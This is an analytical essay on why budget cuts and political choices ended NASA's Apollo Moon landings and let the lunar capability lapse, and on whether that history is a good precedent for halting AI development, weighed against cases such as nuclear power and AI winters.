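# The end of Apollo as a precedent for halting a technology

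## How budgets and politics ended the Apollo flights

Apollo was the United States programme that landed twelve astronauts on the Moon in six missions between July 1969 and December 1972. NASA, the American space agency, had planned ten landings, but Apollo 13 broke down before it could land and NASA cancelled three more missions. Nobody has landed on the Moon since. In April 2026 a crew of four made what The Craft of Change's *The Lunar Winter* calls the first crewed flight beyond Earth orbit since Apollo 17. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) cite Apollo as evidence that a technology can work, win worldwide praise and still stop, and that AI might stop too. Whether Apollo supports their argument depends a good deal on why the flights ended.

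### A race and its price

President John F. Kennedy wanted a contest the United States could win. In April 1961, with the Soviet Union ahead in space, he asked NASA whether there was "a chance of beating the Soviets" to the Moon and back, according to The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* In May he set the goal of a landing within the decade. NASA met it on 20 July 1969 with Apollo 11.

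The Apollo programme cost $25.8 billion between 1960 and 1973, which The Planetary Society converts to about $309 billion in 2025 dollars. In 1966, the peak year, NASA took nearly 4.4 percent of all federal spending. In *Lessons from the Past*, the historian John Logsdon (2014) prefers to measure NASA's share of the non-military money that Congress votes on each year, because space competes with other civilian programmes for that money. NASA's share was 19 percent in 1966, a little over 8 percent when Richard Nixon became president in January 1969, and about 6 percent by mid-1973. At the height of the work, the agency and its contractors employed about 400,000 people. Scientific American's *Down to Earth* reports that 190,000 remained by January 1970.

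The yearly figures below come from the government's budget office. The *Aeronautics and Space Report of the President* lists them in the dollars of the time, and a companion table, *Space Activities of the U.S. Government*, converts them to 1998 dollars.

| Fiscal year | NASA budget, current dollars (billions) | NASA budget, 1998 dollars (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1961 | 0.96 | 4.5 |
| 1964 | 5.10 | 23.2 |
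| 1965 | 5.25 | 23.5 |
| 1966 | 5.18 | 22.8 |
| 1967 | 4.97 | 21.4 |
| 1969 | 3.99 | 16.1 |
| 1971 | 3.31 | 12.1 |
| 1973 | 3.41 | 11.3 |
| 1974 | 3.04 | 9.7 |

When fiscal 1969 ended on 30 June, three weeks before the first Moon landing, NASA's budget had already lost about a third of its 1965 buying power. Inflation alone caused some of the later decline. Between 1971 and 1973, the budget rose slightly in current dollars but fell by almost 7 percent in real terms.

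Part of the decline was normal, because a large engineering project costs most during design and testing, and Apollo's spending peaked three years before the landing. The fall was so steep because Congress paid to finish the Moon landing but funded little to follow it. Apollo Explorer's *Moonport*, a NASA history of the launch site, reports that President Lyndon Johnson's fiscal 1968 budget requested $454.7 million for the Apollo Applications Program, a plan to put Apollo hardware to other uses, which later shrank into a small space station called Skylab. Congress gave it $253 million, eliminated an uncrewed Mars mission, and cut Apollo itself by less than 2 percent. The next year Apollo received all but $14 million of the $2.039 billion requested, while Skylab received $150 million of the $439.6 million requested.

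The Vietnam War, unrest and decay in the cities, and inflation all strained the federal budget in these years. According to Scientific American, NASA's growth made both parties uneasy, because Democrats in Congress wanted to spend more on social problems and Republicans wanted a smaller budget.

### From ten landings to six

Johnson left the question of what should follow Apollo to his successor, Nixon, who gave it to a Space Task Group under Vice-President Spiro Agnew. In September 1969 the group proposed a new goal on Apollo's scale, a landing on Mars before the end of the century. The most ambitious version would have cost $8 billion to $10 billion a year by 1980, according to Apollo Explorer's *Where No Man Has Gone Before*, a NASA history of the lunar missions. Congress gave NASA $3.7 billion that autumn. Even the chairman of the House space committee would not commit to a date for Mars,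 and over the following months Nixon turned the plan down.

NASA made the first cut to the landings on 4 January 1970, when it cancelled Apollo 20, whose Saturn V rocket it needed to launch Skylab, and stretched the seven remaining missions into 1974. (Apollo Explorer attributes the announcement to the deputy administrator, George Low, but NASA's *50 Years Ago* attributes it to the administrator, Thomas Paine.) Ten days later Paine said that production of the Saturn V, the only rocket that could send a crew to the Moon, would stop, and that about 50,000 more people would lose their jobs.

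Nixon requested $3.333 billion for NASA for fiscal 1971, $364 million less than Congress had appropriated the year before. Congress cut another $64 million in its first appropriation bill, so most of the reduction came from the White House and its budget office. Apollo's supporters in Congress tried to add $130.5 million for lunar exploration, but the Senate refused and they settled for $38 million. That sum was in a bill that authorised spending without providing the money.

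*'A Nation of Quitters'* (AmericaSpace, 2015) describes two options NASA considered in the summer of 1970. It could fly four of the six remaining missions, pause for Skylab and fly the last two in 1974, or it could cancel the last two and keep their rockets for later use. Two scientific review boards urged NASA to fly all six. On 2 September 1970, NASA administrator Thomas Paine, who had already resigned and had less than two weeks left in office, announced that NASA would cancel two missions. He said he had aimed to get the most out of Apollo while "preserving adequate resources for the future post-Apollo space program".

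Cancelling the flights saved little, because NASA had already bought the hardware. The chemist Harold Urey put the savings at $40 million, against the $25 billion already spent, and the astronomer Thomas Gold compared NASA to the owner of a Rolls-Royce who leaves it parked to save on petrol. Thirty-nine scientists protested to the House space committee that the money would go to an unapproved project of unclear purpose, meaning the Space Shuttle. According to Apollo Explorer, the committee's chairman, George Miller, told them that they might have prevented the cut if they had spoken up as forcefully a year or more earlier.

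Because NASA renumbered the Apollo missions, sources disagree about which ones it cancelled that September. Under the original numbering, it cancelled Apollo 15 and Apollo 19. The old Apollo 15 was the last of a simpler type of mission, without the roving vehicle that later crews drove. The old 16, 17 and 18 then became, roughly, the 15, 16 and 17 that flew. Sources that use the final numbers, such as Apollo Explorer's *Moonport*, therefore list 18 and 19 as cancelled. Under either numbering, NASA cancelled two flights that September, and Apollo 20 brings the total to three.

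Nixon is often blamed for the cancellations. *How Richard Nixon Changed NASA* (Callahan, 2014) reports Logsdon's correction that Paine agreed to give up the Saturn V, and that NASA itself chose to drop the last two flights, to free money for the shuttle and a space station. Logsdon's own paper places more blame on the White House, saying that Nixon's budget outlook forced the agency to cancel. The two accounts are largely compatible. Nixon and his budget office set a ceiling, Congress lowered it slightly, and Paine decided what to cut to stay within it. He gave up landings for which NASA already owned the rockets in order to protect the shuttle and space station, which had not yet been approved.

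Nixon did try to end Apollo himself a year later. In December 1969, after two landings, he had already said that he saw no need for six more. In 1971 he told an adviser, "I don't give a damn about space," according to Logsdon's book on the period, quoted in The Space Review. By the summer of 1971 he was pressing his staff to find a way to cancel Apollo 16 and 17, and tentative budget plans removed both flights and eliminated or sharply cut Skylab and the shuttle.

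The objection came from inside the budget office, where Caspar Weinberger was deputy director. In *Future of NASA*, a confidential memorandum of 12 August, Weinberger (1971) told the president that the plans were a mistake. NASA fell entirely within the 28 percent of the federal budget that the government could control from year to year, and so, he wrote, "we cut it because it is cuttable", whatever its merits. He warned that cancelling two flights just after the success of Apollo 15 would feed a belief, at home and abroad, that America's best years were over, and that NASA's teams would be very hard to reassemble after a long stoppage. If the flights had to be cancelled, he wanted the announcement paired with money for the shuttle or another new project. A White House note of 13 September recorded that Nixon agreed with him and had approved a plan to find $400 million to $500 million in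 other programmes to keep NASA at its existing level.

On 5 January 1972 Nixon approved the Space Shuttle, a reusable craft that could fly only in low Earth orbit, a few hundred kilometres up. NASA had promised that it would drastically lower the cost of launches. Neufeld (2023), in *Back to the Moon ... to stay?*, adds that it also promised aerospace jobs in California when Nixon was thinking about that year's election. In 1973 NASA's budget proposal stated that "the planned objectives of the Apollo program have been accomplished" and requested no more money for it.

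### Nixon's choice or Apollo's purpose

Logsdon traces the end of lunar exploration to three decisions by Nixon. The most lasting was to make space compete for money like any other government activity. Apollo had formally held the highest national priority. Nixon's statement of 7 March 1970 placed space spending "within a rigorous system of national priorities", and his administration then ranked it low. Nixon also declined to set another goal like Kennedy's, and this confined astronauts to low Earth orbit for the foreseeable future. Finally, he built the programme around the shuttle without settling what the shuttle was for. In Logsdon's view, most later presidents have accepted that space must compete for money, and as a result NASA's ambitions have exceeded its budget for four decades. He allows, though, that Nixon may have judged public opinion correctly.

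Logsdon himself reports that NASA's budget share fell further under Johnson than under Nixon, which complicates this account. He argues that Johnson was putting off a decision, whereas Nixon deliberately lowered the priority of space. That is true of their intentions, but the difference mattered less in practice, because delay can end a programme that needs orders placed years ahead. NASA had stopped ordering parts for further Saturn Vs in August 1968, before Nixon's election. Nixon's statement of March 1970 justified as policy a decline that was already well under way.

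Michael Neufeld, a space historian, goes further and calls Apollo's unsustainability "foreordained". Its core purpose was to beat the Soviet Union to the Moon or at least keep pace, and once Apollo 11 had done that, every later flight needed a different justification. Other sources lend this view some support. *Moonport* says the easing of relations with Moscow was probably the biggest reason for Apollo's decline. According to Apollo Explorer's *Chariots for Apollo*, as early as 1968 the president's science advisers would back no more than two or three landings with engineering goals alone; beyond that they wanted longer stays and more science. Even Wernher von Braun, who led the Saturn V's development, doubted that the money could last. In an interview in the National Space Society's *The Space Shuttle Decision*, he complained that too many people at NASA were waiting for another president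 like Kennedy to offer them another planet.

But "foreordained" is too strong. The United States kept paying for human spaceflight after the race ended, though only to Earth orbit. Weinberger's argument from prestige and the politics of aerospace jobs were enough to sustain that programme through the 1970s, and could in principle have sustained a slower lunar one. According to *Our Fate Is in the Stars* in The American Scholar, Michael Griffin, then NASA's administrator, argued in 2007 that even the reduced budgets would have covered two flights a year to the Moon and four to Earth orbit if the country had kept the Apollo rockets and spacecraft instead of switching to the shuttle. This is at least plausible, since Neufeld puts the cost of a landing at over $400 million, and two a year would have taken roughly a quarter of a $3.3 billion budget. But NASA would have had to forgo the shuttle,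 and Paine had already given up Moon flights for it.

The purpose of Apollo explains why its emergency funding ended, and probably nobody in the White House could have maintained that funding after July 1969. But the flights stopped entirely because of choices made from 1970 to 1972, when NASA and Nixon, working within a smaller budget, preferred a new vehicle to the one they had.

### Public opinion and the fear of losing a crew

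Apollo was never as popular as people now remember. In May 1961, the month of Kennedy's announcement, Gallup found 33 percent in favour of spending $40 billion to send a man to the Moon and 58 percent against. *Public opinion polls and perceptions of US human spaceflight* (Launius, 2003) reviews surveys from the following decade and finds that 45 to 60 percent of Americans consistently thought the government was spending too much on space. A majority called Apollo worth its cost only once, when 53 percent did so at the time of the first landing. By April 1970, according to The New Atlantis, a Harris poll found that 39 percent thought the Moon landing had been worth the money and 56 percent thought it had not.

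Most voters also did not share their leaders' anxiety about the Russians. In 1964 only 26 percent wanted to "go all out" to beat them to the Moon. In a 1965 poll, 4 percent chose reaching the Moon first as one of their top three priorities for the government.

These numbers may understate the programme's support, because most of the questions mentioned a price, usually $4 billion a year. The New Atlantis points to a Gallup poll of May 1961 in which the programme was about twice as popular when the question left the cost out. Even so, the public opposed the expense throughout the decade, both when Kennedy began and when NASA's budget was at its peak, so that opposition is a poor explanation for why the flights ended in 1972. The president's readiness to overrule the public did change. Kennedy had a geopolitical reason to ignore the polls, but Nixon saw no persuasive reason to do so, and in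 January 1970 he told Paine that "the mood of the people was for cuts in space".

Fear of a disaster also played a part, though a smaller one than Apollo 13 might suggest. In April 1970 a failure on the way to the Moon nearly killed that mission's three astronauts. Nixon followed the rescue closely and afterward feared that a later crew would die. Logsdon (2014), in *When Nixon Stopped Human Exploration*, thinks Nixon would probably have ended the flights immediately if that hadn't looked like quitting after a setback. According to Callahan's account of Logsdon's research, one reason Nixon tried to cancel Apollo 16 and 17 the next year was fear of a fatal accident before the 1972 election. NASA's managers had grown cautious too. Harrison Schmitt, the geologist who flew on Apollo 17, told Scientific American that the managers had much less confidence in the rockets and spacecraft than the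 astronauts did.

The dates limit how much of the cutback the Apollo 13 accident can explain. NASA had cancelled Apollo 20 and announced the end of Saturn V production three months before Apollo 13 launched, and Nixon had lost interest in further landings a month before that. The accident may well have made the September cuts easier to accept, but the reasons Paine gave for them concerned money and future programmes. Fear of another accident shows most plainly in Nixon's 1971 attempt to cancel Apollo 16 and 17. Weinberger opposed the attempt with arguments about the budget and national prestige, and both missions flew in 1972.

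## What became of the ability to reach the Moon

Landing a crew on the Moon required a working combination of rockets, spacecraft, factories, launch sites and trained people. The United States let this lunar capability lapse over several years, beginning before any astronaut had flown on a Saturn V.

### How the production line closed

NASA had contracted for fifteen Saturn Vs and kept the option of a second batch for more lunar missions or to launch a space station. According to NASA, on 1 August 1968, two months before the first crewed Apollo flight, its administrator James Webb refused to pay for "long-lead items" beyond those fifteen. These parts took the longest to make and had to be ordered years before a launch. The factories still had rockets to finish, but without those orders there would be no sixteenth. Paine's announcement in January 1970 that production would stop mostly confirmed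 Webb's decision.

By 1968 NASA had little use for more rockets. According to *Years of Uncertainty, 1967-1969*, part of a NASA history of Skylab, the planners of the Apollo Applications Program listed 40 launches in May 1967. By October, after Congress had cut their budget, they listed 24, of which only seven would use a Saturn V. NASA administrator James Webb was also determined to let nothing interfere with the first landing, so he did not want to fight for what would come after it.

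The layoffs began earlier still. The Saturn V first flew on the morning of 9 November 1967. *Between a Rocket and a Hard Place* recounts that later that day von Braun learned that the Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which he ran, would lose 700 people. Some of them had helped build the rocket. Apollo Explorer reports that employment at the Florida launch site peaked at 26,000 in 1968. The following spring a revised budget cut the site's funding by $45 million, all of it from Apollo. Von Braun left for a post in Washington in 1970, and many of the German engineers on his original team retired or took lesser assignments, according to Encyclopedia of Alabama's *Marshall Space Flight Center*.

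Thirteen of the fifteen Moon rockets flew. The last launched Skylab in 1973, and three crews lived there, for up to 84 days. A smaller leftover Saturn carried the final Apollo crew to dock with a Soviet spacecraft in 1975. Skylab burned up in the atmosphere in 1979 because the shuttle was not ready in time to save it, though The New Atlantis doubts that it was still usable. For some time after 1973 the United States still owned two Moon rockets, but it had no mission for them and could not replace them. Most of the remaining hardware went on display. One first stage, which NASA had held in reserve for Skylab and then declared surplus, ended up outside the Michoud factory in Louisiana, and the backup Skylab is in a Washington museum.

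### Whether NASA lost the technology

*Thunder in a bottle*, a Space Review article based on a search of federal archives in five places, concludes that the popular story that NASA lost or destroyed the Saturn V's blueprints and could not build another is partly true. Hundreds of thousands of pages survive, with large gaps, but there was never a complete set. Contractors kept much of the documentation at their own plants, and the builders of the first and second stages did not share theirs with each other. Contractors had to keep documents after a contract ended only if the contract required it.

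Drawings alone would not have been enough to build another Saturn V. The work also required purpose-built tools, including frames that could hold a fuel tank ten metres across, and these had gone for scrap by the mid-1970s. It also depended on knowledge that the workers had never written down. The Space Review compares the drawings to the plans for a house, which do not explain how to hammer in a nail.

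The F-1 engine is the best test of how much could be recovered. Five F-1s powered the Saturn V's first stage, each producing 1.5 million pounds of thrust. When production ended, the manufacturer, Rocketdyne, compiled twenty volumes on how to make the engine. It also recorded interviews with the people who had designed and built it, asking which parts had been difficult and what tricks they had learned. NASA kept several engines in storage.

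In 1992, two decades after the last Moon landing, NASA was considering the F-1 engine for a new heavy rocket, and Rocketdyne estimated what restarting production would take. It counted 248 people with F-1 experience who were still working and 76 retirees who would come back if asked. Reopening the line for an improved version would cost $315 million, less than a fifth of the $1.77 billion spent on the original development (both in 1991 dollars). Each engine would then cost about $15 million if NASA ordered at least 40. The estimate apparently left out the special test stands, and it relied on an aging workforce. However, Rocketdyne had already restarted production of the Delta rocket's engines after a gap of 21 years.

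NASA never placed the order. By the mid-2000s it was instead considering an engine already in production for a rocket with other customers.

A later experiment tested what engineers could do without the original workforce. SpaceRef's *NASA Engineers Resurrect And Test Mighty F-1 Engine Gas Generator* (2013) describes how a team born after the F-1's last flight fired the engine's gas generator, which powers the propellant pump, in January 2013. The engineers had studied the surviving drawings and taken apart two old generators, one of them from an engine at the Smithsonian. They scanned the parts to make computer models and made new parts with a form of 3D printing. They also recorded data that nobody had collected in the 1960s. The generator produces about 31,000 pounds of force, a fiftieth of the whole engine's thrust, so the test fell far short of building an F-1, but it is hard to reconcile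 with the idea that the knowledge had vanished.

The F-1 is a favourable case, because NASA deliberately preserved it and did not take the same care with the rest of the rocket. "Lost" is closer to the truth for the Saturn V as a whole, if it means that the production system was gone. Engineers could have worked out the design again, but the suppliers, tooling and experienced workforce had lasted only as long as somebody was paying for the next rocket. NASA would not have wanted an exact copy anyway. The Space Review points out that alloys, welding and machine tools have changed since the 1960s, so a modern manufacturer would build lighter and stronger parts from new drawings.

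### What kept advancing

Other kinds of spaceflight kept improving. In 1994 a small robotic craft, Clementine, mapped the whole Moon in eleven bands of the spectrum and found signs of ice near the south pole. Lunar Prospector then confirmed excess hydrogen at both poles, and over roughly the next decade several countries sent six more spacecraft to the Moon, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Failure to Launch, Failure to Lead*. Rovers drove across Mars. Shuttle crews launched and repaired the Hubble telescope and assembled the International Space Station, where the astronaut Scott Kelly stayed almost a year, about four times as long as anyone had spent on Skylab. SpaceX cut the price of reaching orbit by recovering and reusing the first stage of its Falcon 9 rocket, and in 2020 it began carrying astronauts.

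Computers also took over the control of welding and milling machines in factories. Lunar science continued without new landings, because the Apollo samples gave planetary scientists a baseline for the early history of the solar system. The halt applied only to sending people beyond low Earth orbit, an expensive activity with a single customer.

### Two failed returns

In 1989, on the twentieth anniversary of Apollo 11, President George H. W. Bush announced the Space Exploration Initiative, which was to return astronauts to the Moon by the beginning of the next century and put them on Mars by 2020. Neufeld writes that NASA's own study estimated the cost at half a trillion dollars within months, and that the plan was "effectively dead on arrival" in a sceptical Congress. According to an essay in Smithsonian magazine that favours a return to the Moon, the usual figure of $600 billion covered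 thirty years and included the space station, and NASA had inflated its assumptions. That may be right, but a much cheaper plan would also have failed, because NASA was unwilling to give up the shuttle or the station. Any lunar programme had to be paid for on top of them, and nobody in power wanted to double or triple the agency's budget. President Bill Clinton cancelled the initiative.

His successor, George W. Bush, tried a cheaper approach in January 2004, a year after the shuttle Columbia broke up and killed its crew. He proposed returning astronauts to the Moon by 2020, perhaps as early as 2015. He asked for only $1 billion in new money over five years and planned to free another $10 billion by retiring the shuttle, ending the space station early and cutting some of NASA's science. For comparison, NASA's yearly budget had grown more than fivefold in the first four years of Apollo.

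The resulting programme, Constellation, included two rockets, a lander and a crew capsule called Orion. Congress endorsed the goal in two bills, in 2005 and 2008, but NASA got no significant increase in funding. The shuttle and the station cost more than expected, and the savings from retiring the shuttle were still years away. Four years into work on the smaller rocket, its first launch had slipped by five years, and there was no extra money for the larger rocket or the lander. President Barack Obama cancelled Constellation in 2010.

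### Why Artemis survived

Parts of Constellation survived its cancellation. Senators from states with NASA centres and contractors, working with the companies, made Obama keep Orion and accept a large new rocket, the Space Launch System (SLS). The SLS was essentially a redesign of Constellation's larger rocket. For several years neither Orion nor the SLS had a convincing destination. From 2017 President Donald Trump's administration made a lunar landing NASA's main goal again, and in 2019 NASA named the programme Artemis.

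Trump's target for the landing was the end of 2024, which Neufeld says was never realistic. By 2023 it had slipped to December 2025, and it is now 2028. But Artemis has survived, unlike its predecessors, and Neufeld gives three political reasons. Human spaceflight supports jobs that members of Congress protect, American leaders want the status that comes with flying astronauts, and China is planning its own landing, which a Chinese official said in 2021 could happen around 2030. The end of the shuttle also freed money, so Artemis could proceed without the large budget increase that had doomed the 1989 plan. Public enthusiasm had little to do with the program's survival. In a 2023 poll, only 12 percent of Americans called sending astronauts to the Moon a top priority for NASA.

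The New Atlantis argues that these same jobs are the problem with the programme. Congress, in its view, has kept NASA building giant rockets to preserve employment instead of using cheaper methods, such as assembling a mission in orbit from several smaller launches. Both accounts can be right. The centres and contractors that Apollo created outlasted the Moon flights by half a century, and they have made the return to the Moon both hard to cancel and expensive.

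### Where the return stands

Artemis II launched on 1 April 2026 with three Americans, Reid Wiseman, Victor Glover and Christina Koch, and a Canadian, Jeremy Hansen. On 6 April NASA (2026) confirmed that they had passed the distance record of 248,655 miles (400,171 km) that Apollo 13 set in 1970. NASA puts their farthest point from Earth at 252,756 miles (406,771 km), less than 2 percent beyond the old record. They looped once around the far side of the Moon without entering lunar orbit, coming within 4,067 miles of the surface by NASA's figures, and splashed down on 10 April.

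NASA plans to send the next flight, Artemis III, to low Earth orbit in 2027 rather than to the Moon, so that its four astronauts can practise docking and other operations with the commercial landers. It plans to land astronauts near the lunar south pole in 2028. SpaceX and Blue Origin are each building a lander, and as of late October NASA had not chosen between them because it preferred to wait for test results, according to CBS News' *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing* (2026).

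| | Apollo | Artemis |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment to a landing | May 1961 | 2017 |
| First crew to fly around the Moon | December 1968, after 7.6 years | April 2026, after 8 to 9 years |
| First landing | July 1969, after 8.2 years | NASA plans it for 2028, after 10 to 11 years |
| NASA's share of federal spending | Nearly 4.4 percent at the 1966 peak | About 0.5 percent |
| Cost of one mission | Over $400 million at the time, or several billion dollars today | $4.1 billion for SLS and Orion, without a lander |

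Comparing the two programs from their start dates makes Artemis look faster than it was. In May 1961 the United States had put one astronaut briefly into space and none into orbit, whereas in 2017 NASA was already developing SLS and Orion. Orion dates from the 2004 plan, so it took 22 years to carry a crew to the Moon. Apollo 8, the first Apollo mission to take a crew to the Moon, also entered lunar orbit, which Artemis II did not attempt.

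Much of the delay comes from a smaller share of the budget, since Artemis never had a surge of money like the one Apollo got in the early 1960s. But that doesn't explain the price of each flight, which Neufeld blames largely on "cost-plus" contracts. Under these, the government covers a company's expenses and adds a fee, so the company loses little by being late or over budget. NASA concedes that $4.1 billion a launch is far too much. For the landers, it has switched to fixed-price agreements and expects the companies to put in some of their own money.

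## What AI writers take the case to show

People who bring Apollo into debates about AI are usually arguing against technological determinism, the view that a possible and useful technology will arrive whatever people decide. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, expressed this view in 2019 when he told the New York Times, paraphrasing the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, that "technology happens because it is possible". The journalist Garrison Lovely quotes the remark in The Guardian's *Human-level AI is not inevitable. We have the power to change course* (2025), along with a line from the manifesto of effective accelerationism, a movement that wants AI to advance as fast as it can: "The ratchet of progress only ever turns in one direction."

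Altman's sentence is easy to refute if taken literally, because people leave most possible things unbuilt. According to Lovely, the most common defence of inevitability is the more careful claim that human-level AI is too useful not to build, and that if one developer holds back, a less responsible one will go ahead. Somebody who believes this can dismiss almost any abandoned technology as not useful enough, and much of the disagreement over Apollo is about whether that answer works.

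Lovely adds that it matters a great deal whether human-level AI takes five years, twenty or a hundred to build, even though nobody can rule out that someone will build it over many millennia. By that standard, a gap as long as the one since Apollo 17 would count as a halt.

### The argument in steps

Written out in full, the argument from Apollo runs roughly as follows.

1. By the end of 1972 the United States had landed six crews on the Moon, so the technology worked.
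2. People around the world admired the achievement, and the country could have afforded to continue.
3. The flights stopped anyway, the lunar capability lapsed, and nobody has landed since.
4. A technology can therefore be possible, proven and admired, and still stop advancing.
5. AI, like Apollo, advances only while people pay for it and work on it.
6. AI could therefore stop advancing too.

The first three steps are historically accurate, and the fourth follows from them. The fifth is true but weak, because it doesn't establish how likely people are to stop paying. The conclusion is only that a halt is possible. Showing that people could halt AI because it is dangerous also requires a premise about why Apollo ended.

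No prominent writer on AI appears to have made the argument at this length, and it turns up mostly in passing, often in online comments. In one discussion of slowing AI down, a commenter listed space alongside fusion research and electric cars as fields that stigma, cost and red tape had held back for decades. Another replied that space had simply lost its investment, and that this would be hard to bring about for AI. In a 2024 exchange about how close AI was to human ability, a commenter recalled a 1961 magazine article that extended the trend in top speeds since 1820 and predicted that people would travel faster than light by 1982. Instead, around 1972, the Moon flights ended and the United States gave up its supersonic airliner and its nuclear rocket. The commenter meant only that such extrapolations can fail, and did not expect AI to stall similarly.

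Longer published arguments against inevitability rely on cases other than Apollo. Lovely uses recombinant DNA, human cloning, nuclear power and arms control. Sharpe, in *What if we just…didn’t build AGI?*, cites treaties on biological weapons, nuclear tests and nuclear arms in orbit. *Can a technology really be stopped?*, part of the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, draws mainly on regulated industries. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) considers a broader range of technologies that never reached their potential because of "safety concerns, cultural taboos, or random events", but it also omits Apollo.

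### A record that stood for almost 56 years

The closest thing to systematic evidence is *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023), a survey by Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts, which studies the history of technology for clues about AI. Heninger looked at eleven series of data on technological performance and marked the plateaus, periods in which the record or average did not improve. He found 18 plateaus, lasting from 5 to 53 years and averaging 21. Six lasted more than 25 years. The 23 periods of progress averaged 20 years, so these technologies spent nearly half of the recorded time on a plateau.

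| Measure | Plateau | Length in years |
|---|---|---|
| Greatest altitude reached by a person | 1970 to 2023, when Heninger wrote | 53 |
| Tallest structure | 1963 to 2009 | 46 |
| Longest bridge span | 1937 to 1982 | 45 |
| Average fuel efficiency of farm tractors | 1940 to 1970, when the data end | 30 |
| Land speed record | 1970 to 1997 | 27 |
| Highest superconducting temperature | 1988 to 2015 | 27 |

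A technology can plateau even after fast progress. Lasers raised the record intensity of artificial light by ten orders of magnitude in 16 years, and then the record did not change for 19 years. Heninger suggests several causes for plateaus, including physical limits, the exhaustion of a basic design, changes in prices, regulation, and research money moving elsewhere.

The survey is informal. Heninger picked out the plateaus by eye, from data series that other projects had collected for other purposes, and counted two slowdowns in particle accelerators although progress there never stopped. The survey makes long pauses look ordinary, but the longest is the Apollo case, and altitude is a poor measure of what happened to Apollo.

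AI Impacts' *Historic trends in manned altitude* (2022) gives the altitude reached by Gemini 11 in 1966 as 1,369 km and that reached by Apollo 8, which flew to the Moon two years later, as 377,349 km, about 275 times as far. After that the record barely rose. Over the next four years NASA progressed from orbiting the Moon to landing on it, and then to longer stays with a roving vehicle, but the destination stayed the same. The only substantial gain, about 6 percent, came from Apollo 13, which swung around the far side of the Moon on its way home because an explosion had ruled out a landing. It went farther from Earth than any of the six missions that landed. According to Scientific American's *NASA's Artemis II astronauts are officially farther from Earth than any human* (2026), apparently no one noticed that Apollo 13 had set a record until decades later.

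Artemis II ended the plateau on 6 April 2026, almost 56 years after it began, by going 6,600 km farther than the previous record, a gain that would hardly be visible on Heninger's graph. How far a lunar crew gets from Earth depends on how widely it swings past the Moon and on where the Moon is in its orbit. Scientific American gives the Moon's distance as 363,300 km at its nearest and 405,500 km at its farthest, a difference more than six times the gain. If NASA had flown to the Moon every year since 1972, the series would look nearly the same. A large improvement would require a trip to somewhere like Mars, which is more than 50 million km away even at its closest, so the plateau partly reflects the lack of nearby destinations.

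The annual number of crewed Moon landings describes the halt better, because it dropped to zero after 1972 and has stayed there. Elon Musk argued in 2017 that this is a loss of ability, which is a stronger claim than saying that progress reached a plateau.

### Why a proven technology makes a better example

Near the end of a TED talk, Elon Musk, who runs the rocket company SpaceX, explained why he wanted to send people to Mars (Bronner 2017, *Watch and Read the Transcript of Elon Musk's 'Boring' TED Talk*). He said that the United States could send somebody to the Moon in 1969, that its later shuttle could reach only low Earth orbit, and that after the shuttle retired it could take no one to orbit. "People are mistaken when they think that technology just automatically improves," he said. It improves only if many people work hard at it, and he thought it would get worse without them. He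 said the Egyptians forgot how to build pyramids and the Romans forgot how to build aqueducts.

The closing of the Saturn V line supports most of this, although "forgot" is too strong for Apollo. Musk was talking about space and did not extend the point to AI. People who borrow his answer tend to leave out his remark that sustainable energy would come even if his car company, Tesla, had never existed, because economics would force it. He called only the spacefaring future "definitely not inevitable", so he did see technologies that pay for themselves as inevitable.

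Apollo has one advantage over most cases of abandonment because its technology had already been shown to work. Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar who has collected examples of technologies that governments and companies delayed or dropped, argues that people underestimate how often this happens because they forget the weapons that were never built. People also misread the reasons. When a state gives up a promising technology because of its cost, its risks or a political quarrel, observers later tend to conclude that the technology could never have worked, and that the state would otherwise have raced to build it.

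Many of Maas's examples are open to that reading. The United States dropped its nuclear-powered aircraft and a Soviet committee cancelled OGAS, an early relative of the internet, but a sceptic can say that neither would have come to much. Maas attributes the early decline of electric cars partly to a feeling that petrol cars were more masculine, and a reader objected that the batteries of the time may not have been good enough. Nobody can make this objection about Apollo, because the machines worked, NASA had two spare Moon rockets, and the price of another landing was known. To explain Apollo away, a determinist has to say that it wasn't worth having, which concedes that a technology won't necessarily be pursued just because it is possible.

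### A halt without caution

That concession does little to weaken his argument, because Apollo stopped because no one would pay for it once the government had won its race. Technological restraint, by contrast, is a decision not to develop or use a technology that could be built, especially because of its risks or ethics.

AI Impacts has a stricter category. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases in which someone could have expected to gain substantial value from a technology but held back because of "concerns about downsides that wouldn't directly affect that actor". Apollo meets neither condition, because Nixon expected little from further landings and the downside that weighed most was the cost, which fell on the budget he was trying to control. His fear of losing a crew comes closest to caution, but it came too late to explain the main cuts.

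AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three cases its researchers have investigated: geoengineering, nuclear power, and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. Apollo is not among them, nor among the dozen or so they call plausible. It is also missing from a looser group of cases in which people passed up an apparent gain for other reasons, though that group includes "AI winters", the periods when funding for AI research fell sharply. AI winters are probably a better precedent than Apollo for a halt caused by lost funding, since they happened to AI.

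Apollo is also absent from the list in Grace (2022), *Let's think about slowing down AI*, but that isn't evidence against it as a precedent. Katja Grace, who co-founded AI Impacts, listed technologies with substantial economic value that had progressed much more slowly than they could have because of concern about safety or ethics. Her examples include vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. American regulators banned human trials of these vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s. She noted that technologies also slow down for other reasons. Alexander Fleming saw what mould did to bacteria in 1928, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939. Grace concludes from cases like these that the economic forces behind technology are "feebler than commonly thought". Apollo at most weakly supports that conclusion, because it had almost no economic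 force behind it.

Another part of Grace's essay blurs the difference between lost funding and restraint. If an AI system would probably destroy its makers, she argues, then it is worthless to them and they have no economic reason to build it. Buyers who came to believe this would give it up out of self-interest, much as Nixon did with Apollo. Such a halt would be more like the end of Apollo than like a ban. But people would first have to be persuaded of the danger, whereas Nixon already knew that the United States had beaten the Soviet Union to the Moon.

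American nuclear power is a much better example of restraint than Apollo, and writers on AI use it far more. Heninger makes the case in *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia*. Apart from plants already under construction in 1978, the United States built no new nuclear plants until 2023, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which was three years old in 1978, tightened its rules until new plants were no longer profitable. Heninger writes that someone told of this halt in 1978 might have expected a war or an economic collapse to cause it. The rules applied only in the United States, but research seems to have slowed everywhere, and countries that still build reactors use designs from before 1970.

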